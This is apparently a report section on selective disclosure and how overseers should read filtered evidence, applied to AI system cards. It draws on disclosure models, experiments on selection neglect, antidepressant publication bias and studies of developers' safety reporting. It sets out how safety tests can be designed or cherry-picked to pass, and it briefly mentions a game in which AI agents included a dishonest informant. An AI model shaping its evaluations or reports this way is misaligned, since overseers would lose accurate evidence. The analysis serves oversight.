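Shin (2003), in *Disclosures and Asset Returns*, applies the idea of verifiable but selective reports to share prices. Shin (2006), in *Disclosure Risk and Price Drift*, restates the model with a firm that has many similar projects. Each succeeds with probability r, and the manager knows each outcome with probability θ. Full disclosure can't last in this model, because a manager whom investors trusted to disclose everything would start hiding failures. Shin concentrates on the natural alternative, the "sanitization strategy" of showing every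 success and no failures. An undisclosed project then succeeds with probability:

q = (r − θr) / (1 − θr)

Suppose a system card shows passes on 14 of 20 standard tests and omits the other six, and the developer reports every pass but no failures. If models pass 80% of such tests and the developer ran each with probability 0.9, the chance that the model would pass a missing test is 29%. The overseer should expect fewer than two more passes, for a total of just under 16 out of 20. If the developer ran each test with probability 0.5, the chance rises to 67%. But such a developer would show eight passes on average, so fourteen passes are a sign that it ran most of the tests. Shin draws a similar inference about firms, where good news makes it more likely that the manager is well informed.

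An overseer may gain nothing by announcing in advance that it will punish gaps in the evidence. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017), in *Evidence Games*, study an agent who holds verifiable pieces of evidence and chooses which to reveal to a principal, who then sets a reward. The agent always wants a higher reward, while the principal wants one that fits the facts. They find that, under natural conditions, the outcome is the same whether the principal decides after seeing the evidence or commits to a policy beforehand.

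In the Dye model, when there is a 90% chance that the developer has a result, the overseer's correct estimate after silence is 0.24. If the overseer commits to that estimate in advance, its average error is 0.011, measured as the squared gap between its estimate and the developer's own. The error is 0.025 if it commits to 0 and 0.038 if it commits to 0.5. No other commitment gives a smaller error than 0.24 does, because the extra results that a harsher policy prompts developers to disclose don't make up for its unfairness to developers that have none.

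This weakens the case for assuming the worst when a developer reports nothing, at least for an overseer that only wants accurate estimates. The better argument for assuming the worst is that it may change which tests developers run. Hart and colleagues' model doesn't cover that effect, because it assumes the evidence already exists.

### A test designed to win approval

So far the test has been fixed. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) instead suppose that the interested party designs the test openly and must report the result, whatever it is. In their example, a prosecutor chooses what to investigate, and a judge who knows that 30% of defendants are guilty convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

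Suppose that 30 of every 100 models are safe, and that a regulator approves any model that is at least 50% likely to be safe. With no test it would approve none, and with a perfect test it would approve 30. The developer can get more models approved by choosing a test that passes all 30 safe models and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. A model that passes is then 50% likely to be safe, so the regulator approves all 60, although it knows that only 30 of them are safe.

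The regulator makes no mistake in doing so. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 7/3 (1 ÷ 3/7), which turns 3-to-7 odds that the model is safe into even odds. A failure proves that the model is unsafe. The regulator's average estimate is therefore 60% × 0.5 + 40% × 0 = 30%, the same as before the test. The developer has arranged the results so that each pass is just convincing enough and no safe model fails.

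Yet the test does not improve the regulator's decisions, even if the regulator updates on it perfectly. Without the test, the regulator rejects every model and is right about the 70 unsafe ones. With it, the regulator is right about the 40 models it rejects and 30 of the 60 it approves, also 70 in total. Evidence improves a decision only if it sometimes makes another choice strictly better, and here a pass leaves the regulator indifferent between approving and rejecting.

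The developer can build such a test through elicitation, if the testers' efforts expose only four of every seven dangerous models and never flag a safe one as dangerous.

The developer can also choose the pass mark. In this example, scores are normally distributed as in the earlier table, each model has one score, and 30% of models are safe. A developer that reports only pass or fail would set the mark at about 0.22, where 41% of unsafe models pass. It would win approval 58% of the time, and the overseer would be right 70% of the time, the same rate as with no test. If the developer ran the same test but published the scores, the overseer would approve models that scored above about 1.42 and be right 86% of the time.

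Here, unlike in an evidence game, the overseer gains from committing itself in advance. If it could commit to approving only models that are at least 90% likely to be safe, the developer would have to design a test that only 1 in 21 unsafe models passes. The overseer would then make the right decision about 97% of the time. The commitment has to be credible, because a developer that expects the overseer to approve models that are only 50% likely to be safe will go back to the weaker test.

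The developer also has to know how sceptical the overseer is. If the overseer already thought a model 60% likely to be safe, it would approve without a test, and the developer would have no reason to run an informative one. Rosenthal (2025), in *Data-Driven Persuasion*, studies a prosecutor who doesn't know the judge's starting estimate. Suppose a developer wants a pass to convince an overseer whose estimate could be as low as 20%. Its test can let only a quarter of unsafe models pass. An overseer that started at 30% would then be right 82.5% of the time, so overseers may benefit from keeping their starting estimates private.

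Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the audience knows how the test works, and give registered clinical trials as an example. An overseer may know the name of an AI test but not how much effort went into running it. Escudé (2026), in *Covert learning and disclosure*, models a sender that designs its investigation in secret and can prove only some of what it finds.

In Escudé's example, put in terms of AI, the overseer starts with a 25% belief that a model is safe. The developer's payoff is 0 if that belief ends up below 40%, 1 if it reaches 40%, and 3 if it reaches 80%. If the test's design is public, the developer chooses a test on which a pass means an 80% chance of safety, and its average payoff is 0.94. Now suppose the design is secret and the developer can prove only that the model is at least 50% likely to be safe. The developer then weakens the test to get more passes, until a pass means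 only a 50% chance of safety. The overseer foresees this, so a pass raises its belief only to 50%, and the developer's average payoff falls to 0.5.

Secrecy has hurt the developer. The developer does better, at 0.83, if it can also obtain a certificate that proves a 90% chance of safety, because it can't secretly weaken that proof below 90%. The overseer learns most when certain safety is the only thing anyone can prove, since the developer then has to find out for sure whether the model is safe. When a developer controls the details of a test, the overseer should therefore want a high standard.

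### Prompts, attempts and checkpoints

The strength of a favourable AI test result as evidence depends heavily on whether the developer chose what to report before or after seeing the results. Suppose that a safe model complies with 1% of harmful prompts and an unsafe one with 20%, independently for each prompt. A developer reports that its model refused all 50 prompts in a test. If the developer fixed the 50 prompts in advance, a safe model would produce this result 61% of the time and an unsafe one about once in 70,000 tests, so the report is very strong evidence of safety. If the developer instead tried 100 prompts and picked 50 that the model had refused, the report is almost no evidence of safety, because an unsafe model would almost always refuse at least 50 of the 100.

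Repeated attempts can work for or against the developer. When the developer can choose which attempt to publish, more attempts make a favourable result easier to get, as in the best-of-k calculation. But in a test of dangerous capabilities, testers often want to know whether the model can do something at all. A model that completes a hacking task one time in ten will fail a single attempt 90% of the time, but will succeed at least once in ten attempts 65% of the time. A developer that allows only one attempt per task, when an attacker would make more, has chosen an easy test to pass.

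When a developer chooses among checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, the value of a pass depends on whether the checkpoints differ in safety. Suppose that a developer tests ten checkpoints once each on the toy test and releases one that passed. If the checkpoints are all safe or all unsafe, and their results differ only by luck, the pass is the best of ten tries, and starting from even odds the chance that the released model is safe is 53%. If each checkpoint is instead safe or unsafe independently of the others, the chance is 82%, the same as if the developer had tested only the one it released. In that case the developer has used the test to find a better model, as one would hope.

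The overseer therefore needs to know how similar the checkpoints are, as well as how many there were. It also needs to know which one produced the published result, because a pass by an earlier checkpoint is weak evidence about the released model if later training changed its behaviour.

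## Do real readers discount selected evidence enough?

Unraveling works only if readers treat a sender's silence as a bad sign, and a hand-picked sample misleads readers unless they correct for the selection. Economists have tested in the laboratory whether readers do these two things, and a few have looked at whether people in markets fail to do either.

### Guessing what silence hides

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the unraveling argument with a guessing game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. A computer drew a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and showed it to a sender, who could report it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed higher. In the main sessions, 324 people played 45 rounds each, for a total of 7,290 pairings.

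In equilibrium, senders report every number above 1, and receivers guess 1 when the sender reports nothing. Actual senders reported 4s and 5s more than 90% of the time and 3s about 80% of the time. But they reported only 44.5% of 2s and 11.0% of 1s.

The sessions differed in whether players learned the true number after each round, and in whether they kept one role throughout or switched at random. The last two columns show, for early and late rounds, how far the average guess when the sender stayed silent exceeded the average number that senders withheld.

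| Condition | Average guess after silence | Average withheld number | Excess, rounds 1–15 | Excess, rounds 31–45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, fixed roles | 2.24 | 1.73 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| No feedback, changing roles | 2.28 | 1.80 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Feedback, changing roles | 1.90 | 1.68 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

Receivers treated silence as bad news, guessing below 3, the average of the five numbers. Without feedback, they still guessed about half a point too high. Always guessing 1, as the theory recommends, would have been further off, at 0.7 to 0.8 too low on average, because only about half of the silent senders held a 1. About a third held a 2, and the rest held something higher. An overseer who assumes the worst about every gap in the evidence will also be too pessimistic if some developers stay silent when theory says they should disclose.

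Silence mainly helped senders with the worst number. Without feedback, senders with a 1 got an average guess of about 2.3 if they stayed silent and 1.3 to 1.5 if they reported it. Some receivers guessed above a number they had just seen, out of confusion or generosity. Senders with a 2 got nearly the same guess whether or not they reported it. With feedback, silence left senders with a 2 about a quarter of a point worse off, and they disclosed more often.

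Jin and colleagues also asked players what they thought the other side had done. Senders estimated the receivers' guesses accurately on average. Receivers thought that senders reported a 2 much less often than they did (27% of the time, against an actual 42%, in the sessions with fixed roles), so they overestimated the numbers that senders withheld. The same pattern appeared when people played both roles. Players who withheld low numbers as senders still overestimated withheld numbers as receivers, so an auditor who used to write system cards won't necessarily read them sceptically enough.

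In one extra decision at ten times the usual stakes, receivers gave up 9% of the best payoff they could have expected, about the same as before. The result also appeared in another laboratory, at New York University, where another 212 people, playing without feedback, overestimated the withheld numbers by 0.45.

### When do readers learn?

With feedback, the error almost disappeared. By the last 15 rounds, receivers who learned the true number every time guessed only 0.03 too high. Receivers with no feedback and fixed roles did no better at the end than at the beginning. No session combined feedback with fixed roles, so we can't tell exactly how much of the improvement came from feedback alone.

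Oversight of dangerous capabilities looks most like the condition in which nobody improved. A regulator is always the receiver, and it may read only a handful of system cards a year. If one omits an important test, the regulator may not learn for months, or ever, whether the model was dangerous. Even after an accident, it could be hard to connect the harm to the missing test. The players with feedback improved largely by lowering their next guess after learning that they had guessed too high. For a regulator, that feedback could be the news that a model it had trusted had hurt people.

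Some overseers are better able to discover what a developer left out. A business that uses a model every day soon learns whether it makes things up, even if the system card doesn't mention it. Jin and colleagues draw a similar distinction between a cereal's crunchiness, which buyers can check by eating it, and the cleanliness of a restaurant's kitchen, which diners can't easily check.

Showing an overseer statistics may not work as a substitute for letting it learn from its own mistakes. After 45 rounds without feedback, the researchers showed players how often senders had disclosed each number, then had them play five more rounds. The average guess after silence went from 2.13 to 2.17, while the withheld numbers averaged about 1.6. The figures contained everything receivers needed to work out the right answer, but they didn't use them. In an early account for VoxEU, an economics website,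 the researchers had reported that receivers guessed better after seeing these figures, but their later results don't bear this out.

### Films without reviews

Hollywood studios usually show a film to critics before it opens, but they sometimes withhold one. *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013) examined 1,414 films that opened widely in the United States between 2000 and 2009. Studios withheld 163 of them, and critics later ranked these about 32 percentile points lower on average than the others, so a missing review was a clear sign of lower quality.

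Audiences don't seem to have been wary enough of films withheld from critics. A companion paper, *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012), found that these films earned 10–30% more domestic revenue, after controlling for quality, budget and other differences. Filmgoers also rated them lower than the critics' scores would predict, as they would if they had expected something better. Studios withheld about 6% of films up to 2005 and about 18% from 2006 to 2009, which suggests that they had noticed the benefit.

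This is weaker evidence than the guessing game because the studios chose which films to withhold from critics. They may have picked films that sell well whatever critics think, and horror and suspense films were overrepresented among those withheld. Brown and colleagues warn that they can't show that withholding films caused the extra revenue, and they doubt that it would help an acclaimed film.

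Restaurant hygiene grades are even weaker evidence about whether readers discount enough. Jin and colleagues note that many restaurants don't post their grades unless the law requires it. Unraveling has clearly failed there, but not necessarily because diners are too trusting of restaurants that post no grade. An owner with a good grade might not post it for fear of looking boastful, as in the countersignaling model.

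### Averaging what is on the page

Selection neglect means treating selected evidence as if it were the full record or a random sample. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, measured it among participants who knew exactly how the selection worked. They estimated the average of six numbers, each drawn from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the guessed side of 100, adding others only if there were fewer than three.

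In one task, participants saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. Anyone who had guessed "above 100" could work out that the two hidden numbers were both below 100, and so were 70 each on average. Including them lowers the estimate to 110. A control group saw the same four numbers plus two 70s in place of the hidden ones, and answered 109.8 on average. The group that had to think of the hidden numbers for itself answered 119.4.

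The selection moved answers by 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where 0 is the correct answer and 1 means ignoring the hidden numbers completely. But 87% of participants who followed a consistent rule either corrected fully or didn't correct at all. A panel of reviewers whose average estimate looks mildly optimistic might therefore include some who allowed for the missing tests and others who never thought about them.

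Most participants could do the arithmetic. When Enke asked directly for the average of numbers known to be above (or below) 100, almost 80% answered correctly. They made mistakes in the main task because the hidden numbers didn't come to mind. When one line in the instructions and on the screen told people to pay attention to the numbers they weren't shown, average neglect fell from 0.5 to 0.3 and the median from 0.5 to 0.1.

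People neglected missing evidence more when the arithmetic was harder. Enke compared tidy visible numbers with untidy ones such as 104, 128 and 148, keeping every hidden number at 70 in both versions. The untidy numbers raised neglect by roughly 0.3, apparently because people busy with the calculation thought less about what was missing. A 200-page system card could have the same effect on a conscientious reader, even if its developer included every page in good faith.

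Feedback helped in the guessing game but not here. Participants who first did six practice tasks and learned the right answer after each pair were no better afterwards. Six tasks is far fewer than the game's 45 rounds, and the hidden numbers varied, so participants could easily blame a wrong answer on bad luck. Overseers could just as easily blame bad luck when a model turns out worse than its system card suggested.

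Selection neglect can also grow with the skill of the people who generate the evidence. In an investment game in *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024), people learned from the results of others' investments, and they neglected selection more when those others were more sophisticated. Skilled investors pass up bad projects, so the visible results make the available projects look better than they are.

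### Too much trust and too little

Readers can also distrust evidence they should believe. In an experiment published by the Montreal research centre CIRANO, Degan, Li and Xie (2019) observed the same people making both errors. Their paper, also titled *Persuasion Bias in Science*, tests a simple version of the drug-trial model by Di Tillio and colleagues, in which a researcher picks where to run a trial.

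Each of two bins held 50 balls, which were all red or all blue with equal probability. An evaluator could accept a project worth one point per red ball, or turn it down and keep a fixed sum. A researcher, who wanted the project accepted, chose which bin to reveal. In the fair version, the researcher chose without knowing either bin's colour. In the other, the researcher first learned the colour of one bin, and could reveal that bin if it was red or the other if it was blue. Researchers did this 84% of the time.

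Suppose the evaluator sees red. If the choice was blind, the project is worth 75 points on average, with 50 from the red bin and an expected 25 from the unknown one. If the researcher always used the private information, the evaluator would see red in three of the four equally likely combinations of bins. One of these is worth 100 points and two are worth 50, so the average is 66.7. An evaluator who could keep 70 points by rejecting the project should therefore accept it if the choice was blind and reject it if the researcher selected the evidence.

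Evaluators hardly distinguished between fair and selected evidence, accepting the fair evidence 51% of the time and the selected evidence 46%. They were too suspicious of the fair evidence and too trusting of the selected evidence. When a computer that always selected evidence replaced the researcher, the gap was wider, at 65% against 46%. Uncertainty about what a human researcher would do may have been part of the difficulty.

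Wrongly accepting red lost evaluators only about one point on average, because some researchers didn't select, so red was worth about 69 points in the human version. The experiment was also small, with 18 evaluators facing humans and 18 facing the computer. Still, the power to select raised researchers' acceptance rate from 29% to 34%, although theory predicted that at this acceptance cost it would hurt them, because evaluators would stop believing good results.

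Distrust can do harm when a warning is true. In *Four Bridges* (2026), AI agents played a game in which one of them knew which room was deadly. In the runs where that agent gave honest warnings, 44% of the agents that voiced scepticism entered the deadly room, compared with 21% of the others. This is a correlation, and it excludes the runs with a dishonest informant, where doubt might have saved agents. Overseers could make the same mistake with a developer's bad news about its own model, which usually deserves belief because a developer that filters its results to look safe would have left it out.

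### Would professional overseers do better?

Most of the players in the guessing game were undergraduates, and none of these experiments was designed to test regulators or auditors. Professionals have more time and training, and they can ask for what is missing, which the players couldn't do. It would be a mistake to assume that regulators make errors of the same size, or that every regulator overestimates safety by some fixed amount.

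Professionals may also find the task harder than Enke's participants did. The participants knew the selection rule and had to pass a quiz on it before starting, while an overseer usually has to guess the developer's rule. Extra time alone may not help much. Participants who took longer neglected selection less, but the relationship was so weak that closing the gap would have taken about four more minutes on a task that averaged 48 seconds. Discussion may not help much either. In an earlier version of the experiment, people saw the estimates of two others who had received the same evidence, and mostly stuck to their own.

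An overseer might have a language model read a developer's report, but there is little evidence on whether a model would discount a one-sided report. The closest evidence comes from *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested how models choose between two groups using records about each. When the smaller group had the higher rate of good outcomes, models chose it significantly less than half the time in seven of eight settings. When both groups had the same number of records, models favoured the better group in seven of eight settings. A developer could exploit such a weakness by publishing passing results from many minor tests. But the experiment varied the amount of evidence, not whether an interested party had selected it, so it doesn't establish how a model would read a system card.

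For human readers, the most promising remedy in these studies is Enke's one-line hint, which did more than practice with feedback and is also the easiest to apply. An overseer could build the same prompt into its review form by having reviewers, before they open the report, list the tests they expect to see, and then mark which ones are missing.

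## What has publication bias taught about correcting a filtered record?

A reader who notices that evidence is missing still has to work out how much to correct for it. Medical researchers have tried to solve this problem for decades. Some use statistics to estimate what is missing from the published record, and others have pushed to register every study before anyone knows its result.

According to *Publication Bias (The "File-Drawer Problem") in Scientific Inference*, publication bias occurs when a study's chance of being published depends on its result. That chance often depends on the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal imagined the worst case, in which journals print the 5% of studies that found an effect by luck while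 the other 95% sit in file drawers.

### Trials that only the regulator saw

Outsiders usually can't count unpublished studies. Drug trials are an exception, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps its own record. A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use to support an application, specify its analysis in advance, and later submit the results. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared this record with the journals for 12 antidepressants, covering 74 trials and 12,564 patients.

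| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the trial as positive anyway | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

In the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94%) looked positive, but the FDA had judged 51% of the full set positive. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had held back the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them.

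A missing article was strong evidence that a trial had not been positive, since 22 of the 23 trials without an article had not been. Positive trials were about 1/23 as likely as the rest to go without an article. An article reporting success was weaker evidence, with a likelihood ratio of only 3.2, because almost a third of the unsuccessful trials produced one too. But doctors who read only the journals couldn't learn anything from the missing articles, because they didn't know those 23 trials existed.

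The filter also exaggerated how well the drugs worked. The average difference between drug and placebo was 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of 32%. The published trials averaged 0.37 in the FDA's data, so missing trials account for a little over half the gap. The rest came from how the articles reported results. In all 11 recast trials, the drug had failed on the outcome the researchers had specified in advance. Nine of the articles left that outcome out, and the other two gave more prominence to a different one.

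Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the exercise with 30 trials of four newer drugs. Journals reported all 15 positive trials as positive. Of the other 15, seven were reported as unsuccessful, six were not published, and two appeared only in a joint article with a favourable headline result. The share of unsuccessful trials reported candidly had risen from 11% to 47%. Journals exaggerated the average effect by 0.05, down from 0.10, and by roughly nothing under a stricter rule about which doses to count. However, the analysis covered only four drugs, and the improvement was uneven. None of the five negative trials of vilazodone reached a journal, while all four negative trials of vortioxetine did.

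### Funnel plots and p-curves

Most readers don't have a regulator's files, so statisticians have looked for traces of selection in the published studies. The oldest approach is the funnel plot, which shows each study's estimated effect against its precision. Large studies cluster near the true effect and small ones scatter widely on both sides, so a complete set looks like a funnel. If small studies with weak results go unpublished, one side of the wide end is empty. The remaining small studies then have larger effects on average than the large ones, and a simple regression can test for this.

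The approach assumes that small and large studies would find the same average effect if researchers published every result. That could be false if, say, small trials enrol patients who respond better to treatment. Andrews and Kasy (2017) show in *Identification of and correction for publication bias* that the regression is a valid test when the assumption holds, but can't detect every kind of selection. They also warn against treating its output as a corrected estimate of the effect.

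Funnel plots failed to reveal that antidepressant trials were missing. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* found no sign of asymmetry in the published results for any of the 12 drugs, although almost a third of the trials were missing. The likely reason is that the missing trials weren't especially small, with a median of 146 patients against 153 for the published ones.

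P-curve analysis uses only significant results, so it doesn't matter if insignificant ones are missing. If there is no real effect, the significant p-values will be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, so 20% of them should be below 0.01. If there is a real effect, they will bunch towards zero. For example, if each study has an 80% chance of detecting the effect, about 74% of them will be below 0.01.

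To test for this, the analyst discards every p-value above 0.05 and divides the rest by 0.05. The current version of the method then converts each result to the matching point on a normal curve, adds the points up and divides the sum by the square root of how many there are. *P-curve works in practice* (Simonsohn, 2025) gives the example of five studies, each with a p-value of 0.01. Each p-value becomes 0.2, which matches −0.84 on the normal curve, and the combined score is −1.88. If there were no real effect, a score that low would occur 3% of the time.

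*On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure* (Morey and Davis-Stober, 2025) recommends that nobody use the p-curve tests. It shows that a single p-value just under the cut-off can cancel out several extremely strong results, and that strengthening one study can weaken the overall verdict. In his reply, Simonsohn, one of the method's inventors, accepts that both can happen but argues that they rarely matter. When he simulated sets of studies and made every result slightly stronger, the verdict got weaker in at most 2.8% of cases.

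A weakness that Morey and Davis-Stober mention from earlier work is more serious for an overseer. The original tests fail to detect researchers who run several tests and report only the smallest p-value. If there is no real effect and everyone reports the best of ten independent tests, about 24% of the significant p-values will be below 0.01. Honest reporting would be expected to give 20%, so the selection makes the evidence look a little better.

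### Giving rare results more weight

A selection model estimates how a study's chance of publication depends on its result, and then reverses the effect. Suppose that journals print every significant result and 10% of the others, as in Andrews and Kasy's main example. A reader finds 40 significant studies with an average effect of 0.5 and 6 insignificant ones with an average of 0.1. The plain average of all 46 is 0.45. But each insignificant study stands for ten, so there were probably about 60 of them originally, and the corrected average is:

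(40 × 0.5 + 60 × 0.1) / 100 = 0.26

One correction for publication bias weights each published result by 1 divided by its chance of publication. Only the relative chances matter, so the corrected average is the same whether journals print 50% of significant results and 5% of the others, or 100% and 10%.

Andrews and Kasy also correct individual studies. At the same publication rates, their method cuts an estimate 2 standard errors above zero to about 0.7 and an estimate of 3 to about 2.8, and leaves an estimate of 5 almost unchanged. A study that only just reached significance may well have done so by luck, whereas an effect large enough to produce an estimate of 5 would nearly always reach significance.

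The hard part is estimating the publication rates. One way is to repeat a set of published studies exactly and report every result. Without selection, significant originals with insignificant repeats would be as common as insignificant originals with significant repeats. If there are 30 pairs of the first kind and 3 of the second, journals must publish insignificant results about a tenth as often as significant ones. Another way is to compare precise studies with imprecise ones, which requires the same assumption as the funnel plot.

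Andrews and Kasy applied the first method to 18 economics experiments that other researchers had repeated. They estimated that an insignificant result was 2.9% as likely as a significant one to be published and then chosen for replication. Part of this gap comes from the replicators, who picked each paper's most important significant finding. The margin of error included zero for 2 of the 18 effects before the correction and for 12 after it.

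### Could the same corrections work on AI safety reports?

These methods need many comparable studies and a selection rule that stays the same from one study to the next. Even with 18 experiments and a repeat of each, the standard error of the 2.9% estimate was 2.7 percentage points. Safety reports meet neither condition, since a developer publishes only a handful of major system cards a year and often has to replace tests that are too easy for new models.

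A single card may report dozens of tests, but they don't amount to dozens of independent studies, because they all concern one model and the same team may have run most of them. If a card has 40 results and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, their average is only about as precise as the average of two independent results.

The selection rule is also unlikely to stay fixed. A developer may become more guarded after a scandal or more open after a new law. Rules also differ between developers, as they did between drugs. Applying the average candour rate of 47% to the newer antidepressants would have misjudged both vilazodone and vortioxetine. If a developer never publishes a failure, reweighting can't help, because there are no published failures to give more weight.

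P-curve is also poorly suited to tests of dangerous capabilities, because it discards insignificant results. In a drug trial the welcome result is usually a significant effect, but in these tests it is often a failure to find one. A developer that wanted to look safe would therefore hide the significant results and publish the insignificant ones. Selection models can handle this kind of filter. Andrews and Kasy found possible signs of one in studies of mass deworming, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out the absence of selection.

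Correction is most likely to work for public benchmarks that many developers report. If outsiders reran the tests behind a random sample of published results, using the same model versions, and released everything they found, they could estimate how much selection had inflated the scores. But this would reveal little about private or hazardous tests, which outsiders can't rerun and which often matter most for safety.

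### Registering studies in advance

Researchers preregister a study by publicly recording, before they know the results, which tests they will run and how they will analyse the data. In a stricter version, the registered report, a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before there are any results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, which could explain some of the gap, but it is so large that the 96% is hard to take at face value.

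Medicine shows a similar drop. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials, funded by a US government institute, of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, none of the researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit. From 2000 onwards, all of the researchers registered it, and only 2 of 25 trials found one.

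Other things changed over those decades, and new heart drugs may have become less effective. But Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 later trials had a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. Without registration, researchers could have presented many of these benefits as the main finding, and the success rate might have looked much as it did before.

In 2007 a US law made registration compulsory for many clinical trials and required their sponsors to post results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compares psychiatric and neurological drug trials that the law covered with ones it didn't. Sponsors registered and posted results for all the covered trials. They registered 64% of the others and posted results for 10%. All 6 unsuccessful trials that the law covered were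 published in a journal, but 10 of the 29 unsuccessful trials it didn't cover were not.

Those companies all needed the FDA's approval for a drug. Compliance was far worse across the whole registry. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, found 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results for 41% on time and 64% at all. The US government had the worst record, posting results on time for 31% of its own trials. The FDA could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day, but DeVito and colleagues saw no sign that it had acted. Turner and colleagues later cited over $5 billion in uncollected fines in their follow-up on antidepressants.

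The FDA still enforces trial-reporting requirements gently. In March 2026 it messaged more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack required results, and asked them to comply voluntarily (FDA, 2026). Foley's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026), a law firm's guide, cites the agency's estimate that nearly 30% of the trials most likely to fall under the law had no public results. Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026) reported that the agency sent noncompliance letters to two companies in October.

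Registering a trial doesn't guarantee an accurate article either. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared registry entries with articles for late-stage trials published in leading journals, and found at least one discrepancy for 74% of the trials. Readers can catch these discrepancies only by checking both.

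### What a list of tests is worth

Even a registry that many sponsors ignore is more useful than published articles alone, because it shows what is missing. DeVito and colleagues could count 1,523 trials without results only because somebody had registered them. Andrews and Kasy show how to include such gaps in the calculation, much as the overseer in the toy test updated on silence.

The antidepressant trials show how much difference this could make. Someone who read every article would have thought that 94% of the trials were positive. If this reader also had a list of all 74 trials and assumed that every one without an article had failed, the estimate would fall to 48 out of 74, or 65%. If the list also gave each trial's main outcome, the reader could reject the 11 articles that reported a different one, leaving 37 out of 74, or 50%. The true figure was 51%. The reader could get this close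 without a statistical model, while funnel plots of the same trials had shown nothing wrong.

The equivalent for AI would be a list of every safety test a developer began, including the ones it abandoned. Each entry would need to give the model version, the number of attempts, the effort put into elicitation and the result that would count as a failure. The overseer could then count the tests with no reported result instead of guessing how the developer chose which results to report.

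AI tests are much easier to hide than drug trials. A trial involves hundreds of patients and many clinics, but a developer can run some AI tests privately in an afternoon and register only those it already knows the model will pass. Proposals to register AI evaluations have to address this, as well as the possibility that nobody will enforce registration. Antidepressant makers gave the FDA a nearly complete record because they couldn't sell their drugs without it, but many of their failed trials never appeared in a journal.

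## What do AI developers' system cards report and leave out?

Researchers have compared published system cards with checklists of what a reader would need to interpret them. They can't count the missing results directly because AI has no register of safety tests like the FDA's record of drug trials.

### A checklist for chemical and biological tests

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined OpenAI's system card for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. They chose cards that were unusually detailed for the time. They checked the cards against STREAM, a reporting standard they had helped write. It covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule) that measure whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons.

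For most benchmarks, two of the three authors independently judged whether the card met each criterion fully, partly or not at all, and all three then settled any disagreements. They also sent their judgements to the developers for comment.

For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one system card fully or partly met the standard on some benchmark. But no developer came close to meeting 16 criteria on any single benchmark. Google DeepMind never met more than 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and Anthropic never met more than 11 of 23. OpenAI met 11 of 20 on one benchmark and 8 of 22 on another.

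None of the cards met the other seven criteria, which included printing a sample question, describing elicitation in full, and stating which results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

Other gaps varied from card to card. On a virology test that all three developers used, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labelled confidence intervals. The missing human scores made a big difference to how the Gemini card read. Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved somewhat. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. (On the virology test, the experts had taken a harder version.)

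This was a small study of one type of risk, and Reed and colleagues accept that others might have scored some items differently. The study probably understates how much developers in general left out in 2025, since it excluded some companies that published too little information or no card at all.

### Which model do the results describe?

Developers can change a model after they publish its card. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined whether outsiders could link published safety results to the model that customers use. They scored nine developers on 29 questions, using only public documents and ordinary access to the models. One person scored the developers and quoted evidence for each answer, and a co-author checked the evidence. When every developer scored zero on a question, they searched for counterexamples.

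Seven of the nine developers published numerical safety results. Only Anthropic identified the exact version it had tested by a name that customers could use to request it, and Abraham and Bucknall gave Anthropic only partial credit. Some of the dangerous-capability figures in its card for Claude Opus 4.7 were the highest scores from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Reporting the maximum is cautious, but it means not every figure describes the released model.

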